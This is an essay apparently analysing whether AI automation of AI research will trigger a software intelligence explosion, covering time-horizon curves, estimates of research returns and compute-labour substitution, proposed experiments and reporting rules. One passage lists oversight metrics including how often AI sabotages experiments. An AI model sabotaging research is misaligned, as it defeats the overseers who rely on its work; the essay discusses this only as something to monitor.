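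Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, shows how hard it is to explain a bend as it happens. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two. On Epoch AI's scale, outside estimates put it on trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed four explanations:

1. The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
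2. Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing.
3. The model had learned general skills for long tasks, so its progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had started.

He thought the first two most plausible, but all four would produce the same point on the chart. He could rule out the fourth only by using estimates of how much AI was helping researchers, and he judged that help too small to explain the result.

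METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did something similar with better access, using Anthropic's index as one source of evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says METR thought AI was probably responsible for the large majority of the continuing faster pace. Only the second finding bears on the dispute, and METR reached it from evidence that Anthropic required it to redact. The public curve shows the faster pace but not its cause. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, and its cause is also in question.

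### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" time horizon, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal objected that this curve more or less guarantees an early date, because infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at an hour or a fraction of a second, so the present level of AI ability has almost no influence on the forecast.

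titotal also objected that the curve rested on very few data points. The critique drew several different stories about AI progress through METR's points, each with its own curve and its own future. Anyone who can choose the shape and set its parameters by hand, the argument went, can find a trend to suit their view.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the model, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the accelerating curve. He relied more on an argument about skills than on the fit to past data. An AI that can already plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them over a month should need fewer new skills to work for two months than it needed to get from one day to two. He also argued that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no maximum task length, so the horizon would have to become infinite by some finite date. An exponential curve never does this. Other defenders of the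 scenario added that nobody had derived it from a curve, and that the trends were used to check that it didn't require a huge break with the past.

A reader of Todd's essay pointed out a weakness in the argument about skills. Learning to finish projects of several weeks doesn't by itself enable a junior programmer to guide a million-line project over several years. Longer tasks may keep requiring new abilities, at least for people.

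Early measurements fell below the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for GPT-5, a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A commenter replied that the curve showed four hours by the end of that year. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes, almost six times too low. But a few months later, Todd estimated about six hours for Mythos, based on its score on Anthropic's index. If he was right, the forecast was off by months, a much smaller error than getting the curve's shape wrong.

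A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, quantified titotal's complaint by fitting four curves to METR's 2026 data: an exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted almost equally well. The table gives the average date at which each of the three curves that don't level off reaches two time horizons. The second, 125 years, stands in for the level at which the AI Futures Model treats coding as fully automated.

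| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The curve that levels off almost never reached either. The same analysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the one assumed at the start. The data were about as likely under an early date as under a late one (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

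A METR researcher replied that the full record since 2019 would rule out some of these shapes, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly accelerating curve would fit best. With the older models added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, and all fitted the bend around 2024 poorly. The extra data did not help much because it came from before the change of method.

Even proof that the time horizon follows a hyperbola would not refute the gradualist view. Lifland argues that the horizon becomes infinite when AI can do any task a person can, however long it takes, and that AI could reach that level without help from automated AI researchers. The two views disagree about whether AI research then speeds up, which the time horizon can't measure once it is infinite.

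## Can past data reveal the quantities the two views disagree about?

The compute-centric and gradualist views disagree mainly about r, the returns to research effort, and sigma, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Capability curves can't reveal either, because they track only the output of AI research. Economists have therefore compared that output with the staff, papers and chips that went into it.

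### Estimating r from two growth rates

While software improves at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this idea to three fields of AI. They measured software by how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance, and estimated research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. They had only an average growth rate for software in each field, not a yearly series, so they started from loose assumptions about the exponents λ and β that made steady growth the typical outcome. They then worked out which values of r best fitted the record.

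| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration after full automation. But two of the intervals extend well below 1, and the lower end of the third is only just above it. Computer chess has a better record of output, because ratings track how well programs play over time. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates gives a figure of 0.83 for chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. This is the lowest estimate, and it comes from the field with the best data, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

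Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected several estimates of software growth and judged that staff and chips at leading companies had both grown about threefold a year. The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply if research effort grew at that rate.

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | Implied r |
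| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, models of many sizes | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold estimate, which puts r exactly at the threshold between acceleration and fading. Tadepalli calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together. His model accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

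Some of the errors probably make r look too low. Most estimates cover pretraining and leave out the gains from further training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Companies also use ideas from outside, such as residual connections, a way of passing information between layers that language models rely on and that became popular in computer vision. A count of language papers therefore misses some of the work behind these models. Ho and Whitfill think that total effort across universities and companies has grown more slowly than effort inside the companies, and dividing by the slower rate would raise r.

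Another problem could make the published estimates of r for AI research too high or too low. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a trained model. As Chan and colleagues point out, the estimates mostly measure how much compute it takes to train one, and nobody knows whether research effort reduces the two equally.

### Labour and compute grew together

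Research effort includes both people and the chips they use for experiments, and the two have grown at the same time. This makes it hard to know how much progress more people alone would have produced.

Ho and Whitfill's second method, which uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 in place of paper counts, illustrates the problem. They estimated that the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold. They also guessed that compute took about two-thirds of the research budget. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output, so they gave compute a weight of two-thirds. Research effort, which combines compute and staff, then grew about 3.2-fold a year.

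The same record gives three different answers to whether research would accelerate once AI replaced the staff:

| Reading of OpenAI's record | Figure that must exceed 1 for acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Only staff mattered | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute both mattered, but labour can later replace compute | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute both mattered, sigma is 1 and compute stays fixed | 0.32 |

The last figure is a third of the one above it, because AI researchers would expand only the input that gets a third of the credit. Ho and Whitfill make the same reduction to their paper-based estimates, which lowers the language-model figure from 1.89 to 0.63. If sigma is below 1, acceleration is even less likely. OpenAI's growth rates don't favour any row of the table over the others.

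Confounding also affects the estimate of software growth. Researchers don't observe software progress directly, so they estimate how much a model should have improved from extra data and compute alone, and count the rest as better software. In an influential 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues did this for language models and concluded that they had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

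Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their algorithms are. If so, a company with excellent algorithms might not use much data because it is already ahead. More data would then seem to help less than it does, and the method would overstate software progress. In controlled experiments, which keep the algorithms fixed, extra data helped about nine times as much as the 2024 paper estimated. Taken at face value, that means the paper overstated software progress about ninefold, which would turn an r of 1 into about 0.1.

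Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of its models. The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the most data have the best algorithms. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year produced estimates from 16.5% to 93% as he varied the correlation between data and algorithm quality from moderately positive to moderately negative.

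### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even after adding published figures for those they couldn't test, the total at small scale was below 100-fold.

They found most of the missing gain in improvements that help more as training runs get bigger. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed about 352-fold. In their reconstruction,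 this switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data made up 88% of the gains on a log scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as companies build bigger models, even if nobody has another idea. This growth looks like steady software progress, but it would stop if compute stopped growing. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Compared with the LSTM, a sequence of ever larger modern models shows software improving by about 63% a year, but compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same sequence shows a constant twofold advantage and therefore no improvement.

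Because r depends on the logarithm of the total gain, replacing 22,000 with 100 would cut r by slightly more than half, lowering the language-model estimate from 1.89 to about 0.87. That is probably too low, since a company that had automated its research would keep its huge stock of chips and could use improvements that work only at large scale.

Published data can't establish how much of the gain depended on scale. In their worked example, Chan and colleagues used an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. That paper acknowledges that its data cover too narrow a range of compute to test for dependence on scale.

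Cunningham and colleagues give two equations for capability that can fit the same past data but make different predictions. In the first, capability is software quality times training compute. The second is the same, except that software quality counts only up to the level of compute. If both inputs start at the same level and rise tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold under either equation. If software then improves another tenfold while compute stays fixed, capability rises tenfold under the first equation and not at all under the second.

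### Two estimates of sigma

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt to estimate sigma for AI research. They kept the innovation equation that most models use, but replaced labour with research effort, F, which combines research compute K and labour L:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. Suppose AI can do everything human researchers do, and compute stays fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on sigma:

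- If sigma is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If sigma is exactly 1, r times (1 − γ) must be above 1.
- If sigma is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. But a sigma below 1 doesn't rule out a large initial burst of progress. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a sigma of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At a sigma of 0.7, the limit is about 5 times.

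Whitfill and Wu estimated sigma from how companies responded to prices. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the cost of compute, a company minimizing its costs should use more compute per employee, and sigma is the percentage by which compute per employee rises. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Much of the data required guesswork. Headcounts included people who weren't researchers, and Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements to fill gaps in the salary records.

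They then estimated sigma in two ways. The raw-compute version treats all computation as equally useful for research. The frontier-experiment version assumes that researchers need experiments about as big as the largest current training runs, so the useful input is the number of such experiments a company can run.

| Data used | Sigma, raw compute | Sigma, frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
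| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of sigma is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If sigma were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments. The raw-compute estimates mostly suggest that labour replaces compute easily, but one change to the price calculation brings the estimate below 1, the threshold that matters most in the model. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar.

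Both versions can fit the same history because frontier training runs grew so much. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of its old level relative to salaries, while the largest training runs become a thousand times bigger. A company that shifts its budget towards compute then seems to be replacing people with a cheaper input. But an experiment as big as the largest training run now costs a hundred times as much relative to salaries. If the company spends a growing share of its budget on such experiments despite the higher cost, it seems unable to do without them.

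The frontier-experiment estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used the ratio of one third that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant by construction. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

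Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about 10% of it going to the final training runs of released models. Everything else therefore used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, not a third as much. If the true ratio stayed constant over time, using the wrong one wouldn't change the estimate of sigma, but nobody has published the past data needed to check whether it stayed constant.

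The near-zero estimate also fits badly with steady progress. If companies could run only the same number of frontier experiments every year and labour couldn't replace them, research effort would have stayed constant, and software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. No clear slowdown appeared. Either companies ran more frontier experiments than assumed, or they learned more from smaller ones, or labour replaced some experiments.

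Researchers disagree about how much small experiments can show about larger models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and may get better at it. Such extrapolation has a mixed record. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data. Their rule gave too little to data, and a 2022 study at larger scales corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that companies following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute in 2023.

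### Two models with the same past

More years of the same kind of data wouldn't help much, as a small example shows. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in AI research, and both triple every year. Sigma is 2 in one model, so labour replaces compute easily, and 0.5 in the other, so labour replaces compute poorly. After three years, AI takes over the research and multiplies labour by a hundred, while compute stays the same.

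| Time | Labour | Compute | Research effort, sigma 2 | Research effort, sigma 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Year 3 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| After automation | 2,700 | 27 | 817 | 53 |

Research effort is identical in the two models until automation, so data from before then give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them, however many years the data cover and however accurate the measurements are. After automation, research effort rises 30-fold in one model and doubles in the other.

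Labour and compute didn't grow at exactly the same rate at real companies. If OpenAI started with equal levels of both, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that its research effort grew 28-fold over three years at a sigma of 2 and 20-fold at a sigma of 0.5. But nobody measures research effort directly, and a small difference in r can offset this gap. Software grows threefold a year in both models if r is 0.99 at a sigma of 2 and 1.10 at a sigma of 0.5. Published estimates of software growth imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.10, a range too wide to distinguish 0.99 from 1.10.

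Compute per researcher rose enormously over the decade, which is some evidence that labour and raw compute are not very poor substitutes. If they were, the shortage of researchers should have held progress back long ago. But this argument loses its force if the useful input is frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with compute. The data also come from a period when compute grew faster than labour, whereas automation would make labour grow far faster than compute, which nobody has seen happen on a large scale.

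Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour may therefore be growing much faster than the company's staff or chip supply, which would provide some of the missing variation. This rapid growth would also make the simple formula for r unreliable, because the formula assumes that software has been improving at a steady rate. To replace it, economists would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the AI share.

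## Which observations would separate the two views, and how early?

Past data can't separate the two views because staff, chips and software all grew together. Cases where they don't grow together could separate them, and AI companies could observe some of these cases long before AI does all their research.

| Observation | Compute-centric prediction | Gradualist prediction | Strength and timing |
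| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research speed-up at a known automation share | 1.25 at 20%, 10 at 90% | 1.1 at 20%, 2.4 at 90% | Almost worthless at 20%, strong from about 80% |
| Software progress that growth in staff and chips can't explain | A growing surplus | A small surplus | Weak, from about 50% |
| Time between doublings of software efficiency while staff and chips stay flat | Each doubling is quicker than the last | Each doubling is slower | Very strong, but only near full automation |
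| Output of teams with far more AI labour, or far fewer chips | Labour largely makes up for missing chips | Chips limit output | Strong if the change is about a hundredfold; possible now |
| Whether small experiments predict what works in large training runs | They do, or researchers learn how to make them | They fail as training runs grow | Moderate; possible now |

The gradualist column mostly describes people who think experiments need computing power. Someone who expects a slowdown because ideas get harder to find would predict the same speed-up as a compute-centric forecaster at every automation share. The two would disagree mainly about the doublings.

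### The links in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest account of what these observations need to measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the rate of software improvement rises as the software gets better, with human labour and training compute held constant. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case where capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

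They break the feedback into three links. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

They put the first link, r, at 1. They think the third link is the best measured, because it follows from how much models gain from extra training compute. It is about 6.5 on a capability scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second link must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra index point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

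Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real speed-up has been less than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is 9% a point, compounded, and they were probably too optimistic. At 15% a point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

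This conclusion depends on r. If software has been improving tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate suggests, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which the reported 9% would exceed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The second link is the least known. Whitfill and Cunningham make the same point in a note for METR, adding that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Researchers could measure the link by studying how much AI speeds up whole research projects, or infer it from spending. The second method multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI by a number that compares better AI with more AI, which estimates put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach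 the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. The calculation assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and it relies on a 2023 study of older models. Still, it suggests that the share of research spending that goes to running AI is worth watching, though no company publishes it.

### Speed-up against automation share

The table below compares the simple formula for the research speed-up with the same formula when sigma is 0.7 and labour and chips start with equal weight. The last two columns give the typical likelihood ratio from a single measurement in favour of whichever prediction is right, if measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

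| Automation share | Speed-up, simple formula | Speed-up, sigma 0.7 | Likelihood ratio, error of 1.5 | Likelihood ratio, error of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.0 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4 | 480 | 8 |

At 20% automation, even the better measurement moves an undecided person only from 50% to 51%, but at 80% automation it moves them to 94%. Accuracy matters as much as automation, since raising the typical error from 1.5 to 2 cuts the likelihood ratio at 90% automation from 480 to 8.

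These figures assume that the company knows its automation share, and an error there would be similarly misleading. If managers believe AI does 90% of the research when it does 80%, the simple formula leads them to expect a tenfold speed-up. They will find a fivefold one and may wrongly blame a shortage of chips. They could make the opposite mistake by asking staff how much faster they work. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up the tasks people do with it, because labour is only one of the things research needs.

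### Software progress and doubling times

Software progress gives an indirect measure of the same speed-up. Economists can estimate how fast software is improving, subtract the part that growth in staff and chips explains, and see whether the remainder grows as AI does more of the work.

If software would improve threefold a year without AI's help, then 20% automation would raise this to 3.9-fold under the simple formula and 3.4-fold with a sigma of 0.7, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. At 50% automation, the rates would be 9-fold and 4.5-fold. Published estimates of the present rate run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, so a single estimate can't show which prediction is right. Repeating the same method every year would work better, because a constant bias would cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues mention a simple yardstick, the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining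 loss, which algorithmic progress cut about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. However, it covers only pretraining at a small scale.

The subtraction can also go wrong. Chips that run AI researchers are part of AI's contribution, so subtracting them along with the other chips hides the effect the subtraction is meant to reveal. A discovery such as reasoning models also leaves a surplus, whether humans or AI made it.

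The time between doublings is a much stronger test once AI does all the research. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 2.6 months. If diminishing returns were the stronger effect by the same margin, it would take 7.7 months, a difference large enough to detect with even a rough measurement.

Before full automation, the same observation is much weaker evidence, because a rising automation share can shorten doublings for a while whatever r is. Companies also won't hold their staff and chips constant just to measure this, so someone would have to estimate what would have happened if they had.

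Two or three quick doublings could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them, then even making that step free only halves the total cost, so efficiency doubles once and then stalls. Likewise, a step that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double. Training runs also make the record lumpy, because Ord's generation time may leave only a few data points.

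Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* why the pace of progress is a poor guide to whether it sustains itself. His model has a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It equals the research productivity that better AI could add, times the fraction of this gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this number. In one of his illustrative simulations, the number never reaches 1, yet human-level AI arrives 2.7 years sooner than it would with no feedback.

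A loop that has just crossed the threshold may be hard to notice. In Burtsev's model, if the number is 1.2 and a round of improvement takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. He also finds that improvements passing between companies can push the whole industry over the threshold when no single company has crossed it, so even perfect data from one company could be falsely reassuring.

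### Experiments that companies could run now

An experiment can separate the effects of labour and compute on research progress before AI does all the research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, and point out that using AI labour in place of people would make this cheaper.

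The size of the change matters a lot. The table shows a team's research output, relative to normal, if labour can easily replace chips and if it can't. Labour and chips again start with equal weight.

| Change | Output, sigma 2 | Output, sigma 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the labour, same chips | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 times the labour, same chips | 30 | 3.7 |
| Same labour, a tenth of the chips | 0.43 | 0.24 |
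| Same labour, a hundredth of the chips | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Research output varies a lot between teams. Suppose output typically differs by a factor of three, and a company compares ten teams that get the change with ten that don't. With a tenfold change, the results would typically favour the right answer by only about 2 to 1, but with a hundredfold change they would favour it by thousands to one.

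Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a very easy substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show how much each input matters today, but they would be almost no help in estimating sigma. Doubling the labour raises output by 46% if sigma is 2 and by 38% if it is 0.7, and no manager could tell those two figures apart.

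The two ways of running the real experiment have different weaknesses. If a company gives a team a hundred times as many AI agents and little happens, that may be because the agents lack the skills, and better ones might do much more with the same chips. Taking chips away from human teams avoids this problem, but teams with few chips would probably choose projects that need few, and they could borrow results from colleagues who have plenty.

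The result also wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because a sigma below 1 still allows a large burst of progress, and a high sigma isn't enough for a rapid takeoff if r is low.

Ho and Whitfill's scaling experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This matters because Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about sigma depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest runs. A company could take several dozen changes that looked promising in small runs, try them in runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large, and check how many still help. Companies probably already have many such results.

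The most informative measurement would be how much larger a training run can be than the experiments that predict its results, and how that ratio changes over time. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs become roughly 90 times as big in three years. Experiments that stay the same size would have to predict the results of these ever larger runs. If they can, compute is a weaker constraint than gradualists think. If experiments can only ever predict runs up to a hundred times their size, they must keep growing too.

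A failure would be less conclusive than a success. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for different improvements. Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that testing at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

Their third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think a software explosion less likely. Chan and colleagues think the data constraint varies by field. In coding and AI research, models can generate their own attempts and check the results quickly, but in biology they may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments.

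One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the whole approach and wanted researchers to study what stops AI from doing real tasks, such as its need for examples or its inability to keep learning on the job. That research would help forecast when automation happens, but it wouldn't show what follows, which is where the two views differ.

### Why revenue, GDP and benchmark records help so little

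Revenue can grow quickly under either view, and it isn't even a reliable guide to research budgets, which depend largely on investors' expectations.

GDP is a worse way to tell the two views apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A gradualist would expect this, and so would anyone who thinks research will be automated first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research for software progress to accelerate.

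Benchmark records track only the output of research, which combines the effects of more chips, better methods and help from AI itself. Companies also train on tasks that resemble the tests, and a test stops measuring progress once models reach its ceiling, as Claude Opus 4.6 had on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by early 2026.

### What companies could publish

Most of the useful numbers exist only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for the training compute of models since 2024, their research spending split between people, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They would also like staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and estimates of efficiency gains at several scales.

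In September 2026, Chan and colleagues asked governments to consider making such reports compulsory. They want companies to give governments and independent auditors evidence on how far chips, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold research back, along with better estimates of r, to help regulators judge how likely an explosion is. Companies would also report the extent of automation and the pace of efficiency gains, to help regulators detect the start of one. Finally, they would report how they supervise their internal AI systems and what goes wrong. According to the paper, existing laws either neglect AI that companies use only internally or don't specify which indicators to report.

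An earlier paper by a smaller group, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describes 14 possible metrics in detail. Many of them concern oversight, such as how often AI sabotages experiments. Others bear directly on the speed of progress:

- **Researchers' time.** Software could record how much time people spend on their own research and how much on directing AI or checking its work. A large shift would be strong evidence of automation, though time says little about the quality of the results.
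- **Staff surveys.** These are cheap, but people misjudge their own productivity. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over, which hides some of the automation.
- **Use of chips.** A rising share of computing power for running AI internally would suggest that AI is doing more of the research.
- **Spending on compute as a share of research spending.** This would rise with automation, but also if a company simply trained bigger models.
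- **Number of researchers.** This is less useful than it sounds, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still need them. A company could keep hiring until just before full automation.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide averages. Averages would protect trade secrets but somewhat weaken the tests. Comparing speed-up with automation share requires both numbers from the same company, because the relationship between them is steeply curved. Under the simple formula, two companies at 90% and 10% automation have an average speed-up of about 5.6, while a company at their average of 50% has a speed-up of 2.

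### How much warning the tests would give

The strongest tests work only when automation is far along. Someone who starts at even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs a likelihood ratio of 19, and the speed-up test reaches that only when AI does more than 80% of the research, even with the smaller error.

The remaining time could be months rather than years. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At that pace, the share would go from 80% to 100% in about four months. However, the last tasks may well take much longer, and this share isn't the same as the automation share in the formula.

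Waiting for doublings to shorten uses up most of the remaining time. In the example from Chan and colleagues' September paper, three doublings take 10.5 months, and progress is ten times as fast as today less than seven months later. If the first doubling takes one month, the first three take 2.3 months and progress reaches the tenfold pace about six weeks after that. A regulator who received reports every three months might not see the first sign of an explosion until it was mostly over.

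Researchers could get more warning by measuring the links in the loop as well as its output. Burtsev thinks a rise in how effectively each improvement produces the next may be detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration. They could also run the experiments with chips and labour while people still do much of the research. It is already possible to cut a few teams' computing power a hundredfold and to check old scaling experiments. Neither test would measure r, but together they could show whether a shortage of chips is likely to stop an acceleration.

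Governments and companies could also decide in advance how to respond to particular test results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* recommends watching for early signs and having strong safeguards in place before AI automates AI research. Chan and colleagues add that governments could limit how much capabilities increase within a given period. Such a limit would slow progress and allow more time to interpret the measurements, but governments would have to prepare it before the evidence was conclusive.

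## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

AI companies have not published the experiments that would best separate the two views, but Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures on how their staff use AI, and METR has tried to measure the effects independently. Most of the company figures measure activity, such as how much code people merge or how long agents run. Far fewer measure how quickly software improves, which is what the two views disagree about.

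### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers code, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the use of agents. The table also includes a later Anthropic figure on supervision, which Chan and colleagues cite.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
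| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Agent running time per workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation | Less than one workday, before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays, mid-August 2026 |

Claude's share of the code is a poor guide to the speed of research. The share can reach 80% while research speeds up only a little if engineers spend the time they save reviewing Claude's code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The eightfold rise is in lines of code, regardless of their value, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

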